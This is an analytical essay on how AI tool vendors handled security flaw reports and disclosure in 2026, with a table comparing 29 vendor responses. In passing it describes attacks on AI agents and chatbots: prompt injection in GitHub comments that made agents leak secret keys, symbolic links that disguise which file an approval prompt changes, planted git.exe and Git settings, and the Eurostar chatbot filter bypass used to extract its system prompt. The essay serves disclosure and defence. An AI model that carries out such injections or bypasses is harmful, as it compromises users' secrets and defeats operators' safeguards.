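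Cursor responded on 15 July, the day after Mindgard published, in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026). The company said it had reviewed the report and found it out of scope for the bounty because customers are responsible for which repositories they open. It said the attack worked only on Windows and needed a file with exactly that name in the top folder. It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor also admitted that it "did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner", took responsibility and said it was changing its process.

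Cursor plainly admits in the post that it had reached a decision but had not told the person waiting for it. The post doesn't say when Cursor decided. If Cursor had sent the same explanation in January, Mindgard could have disputed it or published then, and worried customers could have switched on Workspace Trust months earlier.

Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) objected that the workaround, Workspace Trust, is off by default and that its restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. More seriously, nobody had shown that the workaround stopped this attack. The Hacker News noted that it would help only if Cursor checked whether the folder was trusted before looking for Git. A company that recommends a setting instead of a fix should first try the attack with the setting on and publish the result.

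Cursor was able to handle reports properly. On 13 February it published an advisory for another flaw involving Git, reported by the security company Novee. According to GitHub's CVE record (2026), a hidden instruction could make Cursor's AI agent change a repository's Git settings so that Git later ran the attacker's code outside the sandbox. The record lists version 2.5 as the fix. Three days after the advisory, Mindgard asked Cursor about the flaw it had reported and got no reply.

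The most likely explanation is that Cursor treated Novee's report as within scope, so it could reach the engineers, whereas nobody was responsible for a report that the bounty programme had rejected. This is a guess from outside the company, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to have a product engineer read every rejected report that someone has reproduced.

### Did Cursor fix it before or after publication?

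Trade press reports conflicted on whether Cursor had patched the flaw. The Hacker News reported in mid-July that there was no patch. *Critical Cursor 0-day Vulnerability Enables Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reported that Cursor had told journalists it addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before publication. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also reported that the company had silently patched the flaw just before Mindgard went public.

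Cursor fixed the flaw. In August it updated its forum post to say that the editor now finds Git through a verified absolute path and rejects any copy in the open folder. A planted git.exe no longer runs, even with Workspace Trust off. Cursor told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

That version came out after Mindgard's post. *Cursor IDE* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' record of Cursor's releases, shows that 3.11.25 became the stable version on 15 July. On the evening of 27 July, it listed 3.13.21 as both the stable and the newest version. By 31 July, it showed that 3.14.7 had already replaced 3.13.25. The first version that Cursor vouches for therefore appeared 13 to 17 days after the post and 224 to 228 days after Mindgard's first email.

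The claim that Cursor fixed the flaw on 13 July, before publication, is unproven. It could be partly true, since Cursor may have made an earlier change and then recommended a later version to be safe. Mindgard can't rule this out because it had tested nothing since April. But Cursor did not tie the July date to any version, and its 15 July post defended the old behaviour without mentioning a fix, which would be odd two days after shipping one.

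A fix also has to cover closely related flaws. Cyber Security News described research from early 2026 in which Cursor ran a planted program called hatch.exe in much the same way, if the folder also contained a certain settings file. Cursor's August statement describes how the editor now finds Git but doesn't mention hatch.exe.

Other companies have had trouble making fixes last. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let a repository's Git settings run an attacker's commands before the user had agreed to trust the folder. The security company Sonar found it in April. Anthropic fixed it, but it came back in June, and on 1 September a second way to exploit the same weakness was still open. An engineer who fixes a flaw should add the original attack to the tests that run before every release and look for other ways to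 achieve the same result.

### Publishing and giving credit

An advisory should name the affected and fixed versions and tell customers what to do if they can't update. When a company fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory, customers who install updates promptly are protected, but those who approve each update by hand have no reason to hurry.

Cursor had published no advisory for the git.exe flaw when The Hacker News checked all 33 of its advisories on 15 July. VulnCheck, a security company that can issue CVEs, reserved CVE-2026-63093 for the flaw that day and published the record two days later, with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) lists one affected version, the one that Mindgard had tested, and no fixed version. A customer reading it learns that the flaw exists but not how to get rid of it, which only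 Cursor knew.

Customers who want to use a product may remain blocked from it after a fix if the company doesn't officially announce the fix. In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe* (2026), a customer explained that their company's security team had stopped staff from using Cursor when the news broke. The team wouldn't accept press reports as proof of a fix, and the customer could find nothing official. The customer tested a recent build and found that the planted file no longer ran, but had to ask Cursor whether that was deliberate. A Cursor employee eventually confirmed the change and called the criticism of the company's communication "fair feedback".

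Cursor handled its next case faster, but the outcome was much the same. On 20 July the security company Manifold reported that a repository could make Cursor's command-line agent run any command before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* (2026), Cursor changed this behaviour within three days. Six days after that it closed the report as "informative", and it published no advisory. Cursor argued that the attack required the user to open a hostile repository and that Manifold hadn't shown a way to bypass Workspace Trust. Manifold replied that Cursor had issued a CVE for a very similar problem in 2025, and that part of the new problem remained because the sandbox still stayed off even when the user had turned it on.

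Within a week or two of promising to improve, Cursor was fixing reported flaws quickly and replying to the reports, but it still wasn't telling customers about the flaws. If a flaw is serious enough to require an urgent change to the product, it seems worth a paragraph in the release notes.

Crediting the researcher takes one line in the advisory, and the company should ask which name to use. VulnCheck's record, for example, lists Mindgard as the finder. Omitting the credit gives researchers less reason to report privately next time.

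A company can find stalled reports by measuring how long each step takes, but an average can hide them. If a company acknowledges 99 reports in two days each and the hundredth in 31, its average is only 2.3 days. It should also track the age of its oldest unanswered report and of the oldest flaw it has reproduced but not made a decision on. At Cursor, the age of that flaw would have stood out by the end of February.

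### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

Mindgard wondered whether AI-generated reports had overwhelmed bounty programmes such as Cursor's. Cursor's forum post didn't offer this excuse, and it would have been a weak one because HackerOne had already done the laborious part by reproducing the flaw.

Some open-source projects really are overloaded with vulnerability reports. Jeremy Stanley handles reports for several large projects, whose code anyone can read and search with AI. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) wrote that these projects' processes were "bursting at the seams" by April 2026. People were accidentally revealing flaws before a fix was ready because they had so many reports to manage in private. Some developers also pasted confidential reports into public AI services to get help with fixes.

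A backlog can grow quickly when reports arrive faster than a company can assess them. Suppose a company has one full-time analyst who needs two hours per report, and so assesses 20 in a 40-hour week. The analyst can keep up with 18 reports a week. If AI tools push arrivals to 30, the backlog grows by 10 reports a week. Those 10 take the analyst half a week to assess, so each week of growth adds half a week to the wait for a new report. In general, if *a* reports arrive per week and the team can assess *c*, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*)*t*, and a new report waits (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c* weeks.

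| Weeks since arrivals rose | Reports waiting | Wait for a new report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 week |
| 9 | 90 | 4.5 weeks |
| 26 | 260 | 13 weeks |

After two weeks the company can no longer look at a new report within five business days. After half a year, a researcher who gives the company 90 days before publishing would reach that deadline before the analyst opened the report. To the researcher, the staff would seem to have become lazier or more hostile, though they haven't.

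Duplicates ease the workload somewhat because an analyst can close them quickly, and they can be very common. Manifold sent eight reports about flaws involving Git settings to the makers of coding agents, and five came back as duplicates, according to paddo. Suppose 12 of the 30 weekly reports are duplicates that take 15 minutes each. They take three hours and the other 18 reports take 36, so the analyst finishes in 39 hours and the backlog stops growing. But with only one spare hour a week, the analyst would need 39 weeks to catch up after a week's illness.

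Even when a company receives more reports than it can handle, sorting them by severity helps it deal with the most important ones, as long as someone spends a minute or two on each report the day it arrives. The company could also stop paying for reports, which would discourage people who submit unchecked AI output in the hope of a reward, but it would discourage skilled researchers too. Requiring a working demonstration seems better, because it adds little work for honest researchers and a lot for people who are guessing.

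Stanley was tempted by a more drastic answer, which was to assume that anyone could repeat an AI-assisted discovery and to publish such reports on arrival. Many more people could then help with the fixes. Dahlman (2026) objected in the same discussion that this would not lighten the load, because public alarms interrupt developers and slow them down. He also thought that some discoveries are much easier to repeat than others, since one researcher may use a small model on a home computer and another tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Stanley eventually advised colleagues to keep reports secret only when necessary. Publishing everything looks premature, because attackers could use each report until somebody had written, checked and installed a fix.

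### How long a researcher should wait

A deadline gives the company a reason to put a report ahead of other work. Cursor's conduct fits the finding by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and others that public disclosure speeds up fixes. After 175 days of silence, the company replied publicly within a day of Mindgard's post and released a fixed version within 17 days. If Cursor did make a change on 13 July, the prospect of publication may have been enough to prompt it. Mindgard had told HackerOne of its plan to publish six weeks earlier, though it isn't clear when Cursor heard of it. One case isn't proof, and Cursor might have been about to act anyway.

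Mindgard was patient by the industry's usual standard. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 15 March, four months before it published.

Anthropic is shortening the 90 days it gives other software makers to fix the flaws it finds in their products. From 1 January 2027 it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If a software maker doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. The limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods where a fix is slow to install, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard.

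It argues that the 90-day norm assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else would soon find the same flaw. AI can now help with the fixes, and Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery. Other evidence supports this. The security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and another company, Wiz, found the same flaw independently. The security company Cymulate also reported a flaw like Mindgard's in Cursor's command-line tool. Once several people know about a flaw, keeping it secret protects users much less.

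Under the new rules, Mindgard would have gone to a coordinator on 30 December and could have published on 14 January, one day before Cursor's CISO first replied. Thirty days should be plenty for a company that releases new versions of its editor every few days, but the deadline is much harder for volunteers to meet. In the example above, new reports start to miss a 30-day deadline after about nine weeks of overload. Anthropic tries to limit the burden by sending a patch or workaround where it can, and by agreeing on a pace before it sends many findings to one project. Those promises matter as much as the number of days, because a short deadline doesn't help if nobody has time to write a fix.

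OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline for publishing the flaws it finds in other people's software. OpenAI usually publishes only with the software maker's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the maker can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, if publication is essential to protect people, or if the law requires it. Having no deadline is easier on an overworked volunteer who is making progress, but it also gives a negligent company no fixed date to act by. The policy also leaves OpenAI to judge what counts as diligent.

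In October 2026, after two months of work on the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed a more detailed plan for handling critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the steps. The software's maintainers first build and test a fix, then give selected organisations a head start, then involve governments, then tell a wider group before release, and keep helping afterwards. The maintainers decide who is told early. OpenAI also asked outsiders how long the period before disclosure should be.

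### Do these companies keep to their own rules?

Cursor missed the one deadline it had set itself, by more than three weeks.

Anthropic has been more lenient as a reporter than its policy requires. It acknowledged that it still hadn't published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the affected maintainers another 30 days. The extension was probably considerate, but it also shows maintainers that the deadline can slip.

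Its record on flaws in its own products is harder to judge. The weakness in Claude Code was still only partly fixed on 1 September, at least four months after Sonar found it. That would far exceed a 30-day limit counted from the first report, but the second route may have been found much later. Other companies did no better. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) counted eight such flaws in seven coding agents, four of them unpatched when the findings were published.

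Anthropic reserves the right to publish other companies' security flaws after a deadline, but its own model safety bounty requires researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. This difference makes sense for jailbreaks that Anthropic can't fully fix, but not for ordinary software flaws in Claude Code, which it can fix like any other company.

OpenAI would consider itself free to publish a flaw it found in another company's product if that company dismissed its report and seemed unlikely to act. When Cymulate reported a git.exe flaw in the Codex desktop app, OpenAI closed the report as "not applicable". By the standard OpenAI applies to other companies, Cymulate was entitled to publish. OpenAI also generally doesn't take part in bug bounties when it reports flaws, so if it had found the flaw in Cursor, an invitation to a private bounty programme would have been of little use.

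A company that sets deadlines for others could publish how long it took to fix flaws outsiders reported to it, including the slowest case. Overworked maintainers would then have better reason to accept a 30-day limit from a company with a large security team, and customers could see whether that team meets the same limit.

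## What different vendors did with the same report

Cursor left Mindgard's report unanswered for months, but one case can't show whether AI companies usually behave like that. Cases where a researcher reports the same flaw to several companies are better evidence, because differences in the outcome depend more on the companies and less on the flaw. At least six such comparisons appeared between April and September 2026, all involving AI tools for programmers.

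### Six flaws and 29 responses

The first comparison concerned agents that read bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub, both of which strangers can write. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how planted instructions made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal a project's secret access keys.

Two others involved symbolic links. A symbolic link looks like an ordinary file but leads to another one, so a program that writes to the link changes the other file. For the security company Adversa, Utevsky (2026) tested five companies' tools in *SymJack*, and Wiz's *GhostApproval* covers six. Most of these tools showed the user a request to change a harmless file, but the change went to a sensitive one. A few of the tools in Wiz's tests made the change before asking for approval, or never asked.

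Cymulate, which sells security testing, made two comparisons. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* (2026) reported planted programs like Mindgard's git.exe. Their second article, *CVE-2026-35603* (2026), described a Windows folder that any user of a shared computer could write to. Settings left there applied to everyone who used the AI tool on that machine, including administrators.

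The last comparison was Manifold's work on hostile Git settings.

The table gives the latest reported state of each case. A dash means that the sources report no date, verdict, payment, fix or CVE.

| Flaw and publication date | Company or product | Reported | Verdict | Payment | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub agents, 15 April 2026 | Anthropic | October 2025 | Accepted as critical | $100 | One command blocked, warning added to documentation | None |
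| GitHub agents | Google | — | Accepted | $1,337 | — | None |
| GitHub agents | GitHub | — | Closed, then reopened as a known limitation | $500 | None promised | None |
| SymJack, 26 May | Anthropic | — | Out of scope | — | Partial, in 2.1.129 | — |
| SymJack | Google | — | Declined | — | — | — |
| SymJack | Cursor | — | Duplicate | — | — | — |
| SymJack | xAI | — | No answer by publication | — | — | — |
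| SymJack | GitHub | — | No answer by publication | — | — | — |
| Planted programs, 4 June | Google | 4 January | Valid | — | None by publication | — |
| Planted programs | Cursor | 10 February | Informative | — | None by publication | — |
| Planted programs | GitHub | 11 February | Valid, low severity | Yes, amount not given | None promised | — |
| Planted programs | OpenAI | 2 March | Not applicable | — | None by publication | — |
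| Shared settings, 17 June | Anthropic | 5 January | Accepted | — | Fixed | CVE-2026-35603 |
| Shared settings | Cursor | 12 January | None after five months | — | None by publication | — |
| Shared settings | OpenAI | 16 February | Reproduced, later marked "unresolved" | — | None promised | — |
| Shared settings | Google | — | Documentation update | — | None by publication | — |
| GhostApproval, 8 July | Anthropic | 14 February | Outside threat model | — | Warning added, date disputed | — |
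| GhostApproval | Google | 26 February | Accepted | — | Fixed 22 May | Under consideration |
| GhostApproval | Cursor | 27 February | Accepted | — | Fixed in 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
| GhostApproval | AWS | 5 March | Accepted | — | Fixed 27 May | CVE-2026-12958 |
| GhostApproval | Augment | 12 February | Acknowledged only | — | None by publication | — |
| GhostApproval | Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged only | — | None by publication | — |
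| Git settings, 2 September | goose | — | Accepted | — | Fixed in 1.44.0 | CVE-2026-72718 |
| Git settings | OpenAI | — | Accepted | — | Fixed | Three |
| Git settings | Anthropic | — | — | — | One flaw fixed, one open on 1 September | — |
| Git settings | Cursor | — | — | — | Fixed | — |
| Git settings | Qwen Code | — | Accepted | — | None by 1 September | — |
| Git settings | Grok Build (xAI) | 1 July (earlier report) | Informative | — | None by 1 September | — |
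| Git settings | Hermes Agent | — | No answer | — | None by 1 September | CVE-2026-71963 |

Seven of the 29 responses included a complete fix, and five of those seven have a CVE.

### Opposite verdicts from one company

In June, Kalendarov and colleagues called Anthropic's handling of the shared folder the strongest among four vendors and Cursor the least responsive. Three weeks later, Wiz listed Cursor among three companies that had promptly fixed the problem Wiz found. Anthropic was the only one of six companies to reject Wiz's finding.

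OpenAI's decisions are the hardest to reconcile. In March it rejected the report about planted programs, arguing that an attacker who could replace git.exe remotely already had access to the system. Kalendarov and colleagues explained that the attacker only had to put a second git.exe in a project that someone would open, not replace the existing one, but OpenAI upheld its decision. By September it had fixed the flaw involving Git settings and published three CVEs. In one of its records, which The Hacker News quotes, OpenAI warns that the attacker's code runs outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt, both of which were also true of the planted program.

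If anything, the flaw that OpenAI accepted was harder to exploit. Cloning a repository also copies a planted git.exe, but not the hostile Git settings, which have to arrive in an archive or on a shared drive. OpenAI may have changed its mind between March and September, or different people may have judged the two reports.

Google fixed the symbolic link flaw that Wiz reported in Antigravity, its AI code editor, but declined Adversa's report. It classed Adversa's attack as users attacking themselves, because the victim has to download a hostile project and approve a command. Wiz's attack also required the victim to download a hostile project and approve a change. One difference is that Wiz's attack changed files outside the project, while Adversa's attack on Gemini CLI changed the tool's settings inside it. A vendor could reasonably guard more strictly against changes outside the project,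 though the altered settings later caused the attacker's code to run with all of the user's privileges. Google is not reported to have given this difference as its reason.

Anthropic's verdicts mostly follow one rule, though they look inconsistent. Users who have agreed to trust a folder are responsible for what is in it. In the shared-folder attack, the victims hadn't agreed to anything, and the attacker was another user of the same computer. The command in the Git settings ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project. In both symbolic-link attacks, the user had trusted the folder and approved the change. A rule like this lets researchers predict which reports Anthropic will accept.

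The rule is weakest when the approval prompt names the wrong file. In Wiz's test, the model's written reasoning identified the file as a link to Claude's settings, but the prompt showed only the link's harmless-looking name. This was a flaw, judged by whether the user saw and chose the action. Anthropic's bounty rules also excluded symbolic links used to bypass permission prompts. Utevsky thought this exclusion was meant for shortcuts developers make for themselves, not for links an attacker hides in a project.

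Anthropic improved the prompt anyway. Utevsky found that version 2.1.129 of Claude Code showed warnings that 2.1.128 had not, and described the report as "rejected on paper, and fixed in practice". The improvement was incomplete, because the warning for one settings file still named the link. Anthropic told Wiz that on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw, it had added a warning to the edit prompt in version 2.1.32. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, so the first warning may have missed some cases.

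Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either report led to a change. Wiz had asked Anthropic and thought it had declined to comment, but Anthropic later said the reply was an automatic one from its triage system. A dated line in the release notes would have settled the question.

Cursor's response to Adversa may also have been better than it looks. Adversa counted it as a refusal, but Cursor had called the report a duplicate, which can mean that a company has already accepted someone else's report of the same flaw. Wiz had reported a similar flaw in February, and Cursor published a CVE for it ten days after Adversa's article. Cursor may have meant Wiz's report, although the CVE covers Cursor's main editor and Adversa had tested the command-line tool.

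### Paid and still unfixed

GitHub paid Cymulate for its report on planted programs, rated the flaw low severity and closed the case as "resolved". Despite that status, it told the researchers that "the behavior may not be changed immediately", and Copilot's command-line tool could still run a stranger's program before asking whether the user trusted the folder.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as informative, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then took apart Copilot's code and found a filter meant to keep access keys away from the commands the agent runs. Because GitHub had already built a defence against this leak, it could hardly maintain that the leak didn't matter. It reopened the report and paid him $500, but still called the problem an "architectural limitation". It said that it was exploring further restrictions and thanked him for starting "some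 great internal discussions", which seem to be what the payment was for.

Anthropic rated the same kind of attack 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It blocked the command Guan used to read the keys, but he pointed out that another command would reveal the same information. Google paid 13 times as much, though the difference probably reflects the two companies' price lists more than how seriously they took the problem. Guan doesn't mention a fix from Google.

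Researchers may still value a payment as a sign that someone read their work, but customers learn very little from it. When a company advertises its total bounty payments, customers should ask how many of the paid reports led to product changes and how long those changes took.

### Fixed without telling customers

When Lyons (2026) reported Guan's findings in April, in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, none of the three vendors, Anthropic, Google and GitHub, had published an advisory or a CVE for them. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version and that, without an advisory, "those users may never know they are vulnerable".

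GitHub has a partial defence because its agent runs on GitHub's servers, so customers have no update to install. Customers might still want to replace keys that an attacker could have taken. The defence is weaker for Anthropic's tool, since its users choose which version to run. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted changes. Existing users may never see that warning.

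GitHub's policy of not disclosing low-severity reports creates a similar gap, because GitHub sets the severity itself and benefits when flaws go undisclosed. After it lowered the rating of the planted-program flaw, customers could learn about the flaw only from Cymulate.

Sometimes the notice comes well after the fix. Wiz dates both Cursor's CVE and its fix, in version 3.0, to 5 June. But The Hacker News reports that Mindgard was already testing version 3.2.16 on 30 April, so the fix seems to have been available at least five weeks before the notice. A short delay can be sensible because it lets people update before attackers read the details, but it only helps customers who install updates promptly.

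AWS handled Wiz's finding better. It published a bulletin, thanked Wiz, explained that the fix would install automatically in most cases, and told customers what to do if their network blocked automatic updates. Wiz praised AWS and Google for speed, but their fixes took 83 and 85 days, so both would have missed the 30-day limit that Anthropic is about to set for serious flaws.

Anthropic emailed affected customers before it moved Claude Code's shared settings to a protected folder. It deserves credit for this, but it had little choice, because companies that kept settings in the old folder had to move them, and an unannounced change would have broken their installations. Most security fixes break nothing, so a company can stay silent about them without anyone complaining.

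The number of CVEs is also a poor measure of openness, and a buyer who relied on it would wrongly rank the makers of Hermes Agent above Cursor. According to Hyrax, a security vendor, VulnCheck issued the CVE for Hermes Agent after six attempts to reach its makers through five channels had produced no assessment of the report. Cursor fixed its flaw involving Git settings, but the published accounts mention no CVE for it.

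### How much the comparisons can show

Opposite answers to similar reports show that a company can be inconsistent, but they aren't enough to rank companies, because each company appears only a few times and the products differ. Two companies could apply the same standard to these flaws and reach different verdicts. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a planted settings file could also switch off the sandbox, which made the flaw worse there than in the other tools. SymJack needed a different target in Cursor, because Cursor asks before it starts a server that a project has added.

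The researchers also affect the outcome. Guan got GitHub to reopen his report by producing evidence from the company's own code, while Cymulate's rebuttals to OpenAI and Cursor changed nothing. The difference may reflect the companies, or Guan may have had better evidence.

Five of the six comparisons come from companies that sell security. Cymulate's articles advertise tests for the attacks they describe, and Wiz's article explains how its own product detects them. A flaw attracts more attention when it affects several famous products, and a dismissive vendor makes a better story. The reports may still be accurate, but readers mostly get the researchers' version of the correspondence. In Cymulate's version, Kalendarov and colleagues contradict themselves, writing that only GitHub properly assessed and validated their report, and later that Google accepted the same flaw as valid after a long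 exchange.

The entries without a fix can also go out of date. Cymulate had to update its article after AWS issued a CVE for a separate flaw in Kiro, AWS's AI code editor. In the summer, Cursor changed how its main editor finds Git, but that change may not cover Cymulate's report, which was about the command-line tool and a different program.

Vendors look better in a larger set of cases. BeyondMachines describes a six-month investigation by Ari Marzouk, who found more than 30 flaws in over ten AI coding products. The flaws led to 24 CVEs and to advisories from major vendors, a much higher proportion than in the table. Marzouk's cases are also a selection, so the true rate is unknown.

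The six comparisons also don't cover everything that researchers found in 2026. In September, *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported a flaw that affected plugins for Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. In November, *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) described a group of flaws in five popular tools, including Cursor and Claude Desktop.

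## Answering critics in public and through lawyers

Most of the companies in those comparisons had weeks or months to handle a report privately. Once a researcher publishes or sets a publication date, customers and reporters want an answer within hours. The company can confirm the flaw, dispute it with evidence, play it down, attack the critic's motives, use copyright or computer-crime law, or sue.

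How a company responds also affects people who haven't reported anything yet. Someone who finds the next flaw can look up how the company treated the last researcher, and may then keep quiet or publish without warning the company. Doe and Whittaker's survey showed that legal threats can have this effect. There is less evidence about milder replies, such as a dismissive press statement, so their effect on later researchers is mostly inferred.

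### Eurostar and the lost report

Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and the European mainland, deploys AI but doesn't develop it. In 2025 its website used a chatbot built on a large language model to answer customers' general questions. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in the chatbot.

Whenever a customer sent a message, the browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server. A filter checked each new message and attached a signature if it passed. But the server verified only the newest signature, as Willing (2025) explains in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. Donald could therefore rewrite earlier messages in his own browser and end with a harmless one, and the model received his text as if the filter had approved it. He used this to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions.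 The chat window also ran whatever web code the model produced, and the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

Donald emailed Eurostar's published reporting address on 11 June and again on 18 June but got no reply. On 7 July his firm contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. About a week later, Eurostar told the firm to use its reporting programme, which Donald had already done, according to Briefly's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, which quotes The Register. On 31 July the firm learned that Eurostar had no record of his report. Eurostar had since handed the programme to an outside company and opened a new web form, and the June email had not been transferred. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost the same way.

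According to Pen Test Partners, a Eurostar security executive suggested during the LinkedIn exchange that the firm's continued attempts to draw attention to the flaws could look like blackmail (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure*, 2025). Donald replied in the firm's write-up that blackmail "requires a threat to be made" and that there had been none.

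The remark is easier to understand if the executive had not seen the June emails and knew only that a stranger from a company that sells security testing had contacted them on LinkedIn about flaws. But searching the old mailbox would have cleared up the confusion, and Eurostar later found the email and admitted overlooking it.

It then fixed at least some of the flaws. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed all the fixes before publishing, but quotes Donald as still not knowing "if they even fully fixed every issue". Pen Test Partners published on 22 December, 194 days after its first email.

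### Eurostar's technical defence

In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a login protected all customer data. That is a substantial defence. mldangelo, a developer who works on Promptfoo, a rival testing tool, argues that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities. Getting past the filter of a chatbot that can't take actions only lets a user change the text it produces. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts voluntarily. Malicious code that runs only in the attacker's own chat window harms nobody else, though mldangelo agrees that Eurostar should have fixed that bug.

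This seems largely right about what Donald demonstrated, and he conceded that the issues "weren't desperately serious". But the made-up identifiers left open whether one visitor could read or tamper with another's chat. Donald didn't test this because doing so would have involved other people's conversations. Only Eurostar could settle the question, and its statement didn't do so, because a customer login doesn't protect what people type into a public chatbot.

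Eurostar could have made its technical case to Donald in a short email in June. By December it was too late for that case to get much attention. The Register, SiliconANGLE and Hackread (*Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*) all put the blackmail accusation in their headlines.

### Confirming the flaw

Publicly confirming a security criticism can invite lawsuits and bad press, and it can help attackers if no fix is ready. But it also gives customers information they can act on and shows researchers that the company will admit a mistake.

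Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, handled a security report badly but then gave one of the better public replies of 2026. Adnan Khan had found a flaw in the automated jobs that build Cline's software. An attacker could plant files in storage that the jobs share, and when a nightly job loaded them, the attacker would gain access to the credentials Cline uses to publish new versions. Khan reported this on 1 January. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) lists a follow-up email on 8 January, which Cline also ignored. Khan published on 9 February.

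Cline admitted in its post-mortem that nobody had dealt with the report until then. It removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes of Khan's post and began replacing the credentials. It also admitted that its staff had deleted the wrong credential and left an exposed one working. They had checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 17 February somebody used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software.

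The post-mortem credits Khan by name and gives dates that embarrass the company. The detail about the management page is also useful to other companies that check their credentials there. Cline wrote the post-mortem after an attack it could hardly have hidden, so it isn't known whether the company would have been as frank if nobody had used the credential. Researchers who read it may also draw the awkward lesson that going public works better than reporting privately, since Khan's private report got nowhere for 39 days and his public one got a response in half an hour.

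### Playing it down

Many reports exaggerate, and a company that knows the limits of a flaw should state them, as Eurostar usefully did with its point about the login. But a company should not reassure people before it has checked.

Lovable is a Swedish company whose AI builds apps from plain-language descriptions. In April 2026 an anonymous user posted on X that anyone with a free account could read other customers' conversations with the AI, and that someone had reported this 48 days earlier. Lovable replied several hours later, and Sifted's *Lovable denies mass data breach* (2026) described the reply as a denial. But late on 20 April, as The Stack reported, Lovable admitted that in February "we accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects". According to the user, Lovable had since protected new projects but left existing ones exposed.

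Lovable says in *Our response to the April 2026 incident* that the exposure lasted from 3 February to 20 April and that it has fixed the problem. It is also retraining all the HackerOne staff who sort its vulnerability reports, which suggests it thinks they misjudged this one.

Lovable's denial had some basis. Private projects were never affected, and a snooper needed a link to the project. "Breach" can mean a break-in, and nobody had broken in. But someone who makes an app public doesn't necessarily expect to publish the conversation that produced it, and Lovable itself had made chats private by default by December 2025. Customers who believed the denial had no reason to check whether they had pasted a password into a chat. Researchers and reporters will probably be slower to accept Lovable's next denial, even if it is right.

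### Disputing the claim or attacking the critic

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent. The security company SquareX claimed to have found a hidden interface in Comet that attackers could use to run commands on a user's computer. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, Perplexity called the claim "entirely false" and said the attack worked only if the user switched on developer mode, gave consent and installed an extra component by hand.

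If that was correct, it was a strong argument, because an attacker who can talk a user through all those steps could probably get the same user to run a malicious program directly. SquareX answered that outside researchers had reproduced the attack, and that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after seeing the demonstration. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* likewise reported that Perplexity had taken steps to block the attack while disputing the research. SquareX's head of research said the change was not publicly documented, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*.

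The update doesn't prove SquareX was right, because a company can sensibly switch off a feature few people need even if it thinks the attack is unrealistic. But a silent change alongside a flat denial looks like concealment. Perplexity could have published a short note saying it had disabled the interface as a precaution and explaining why it still considered the attack impractical. Cursor had a similar problem when it publicly defended the behaviour Mindgard had reported and then changed it.

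Perplexity also described SquareX's work as part of a wider problem of "fake security research". Companies have grounds for this kind of complaint, since SquareX sells browser security and gains when people worry about browsers. Customers are entitled to know that, but a company can tell them in one sentence. The commercial motive doesn't show whether the attack needs developer mode, which an independent tester could establish in an afternoon. A technical rebuttal also shows the next researcher what a convincing report must demonstrate. An attack on motives gives researchers nothing to correct, and even those who sell nothing may reasonably wonder what the company will say about them.

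Demands for money need more care. A researcher who writes "pay me or I publish" is making a threat, but one who asks whether the company has a bounty, or says she will publish on 1 October whatever happens, is not. The difference is easiest to miss when a researcher asks about a bounty and gives a publication date in the same email.

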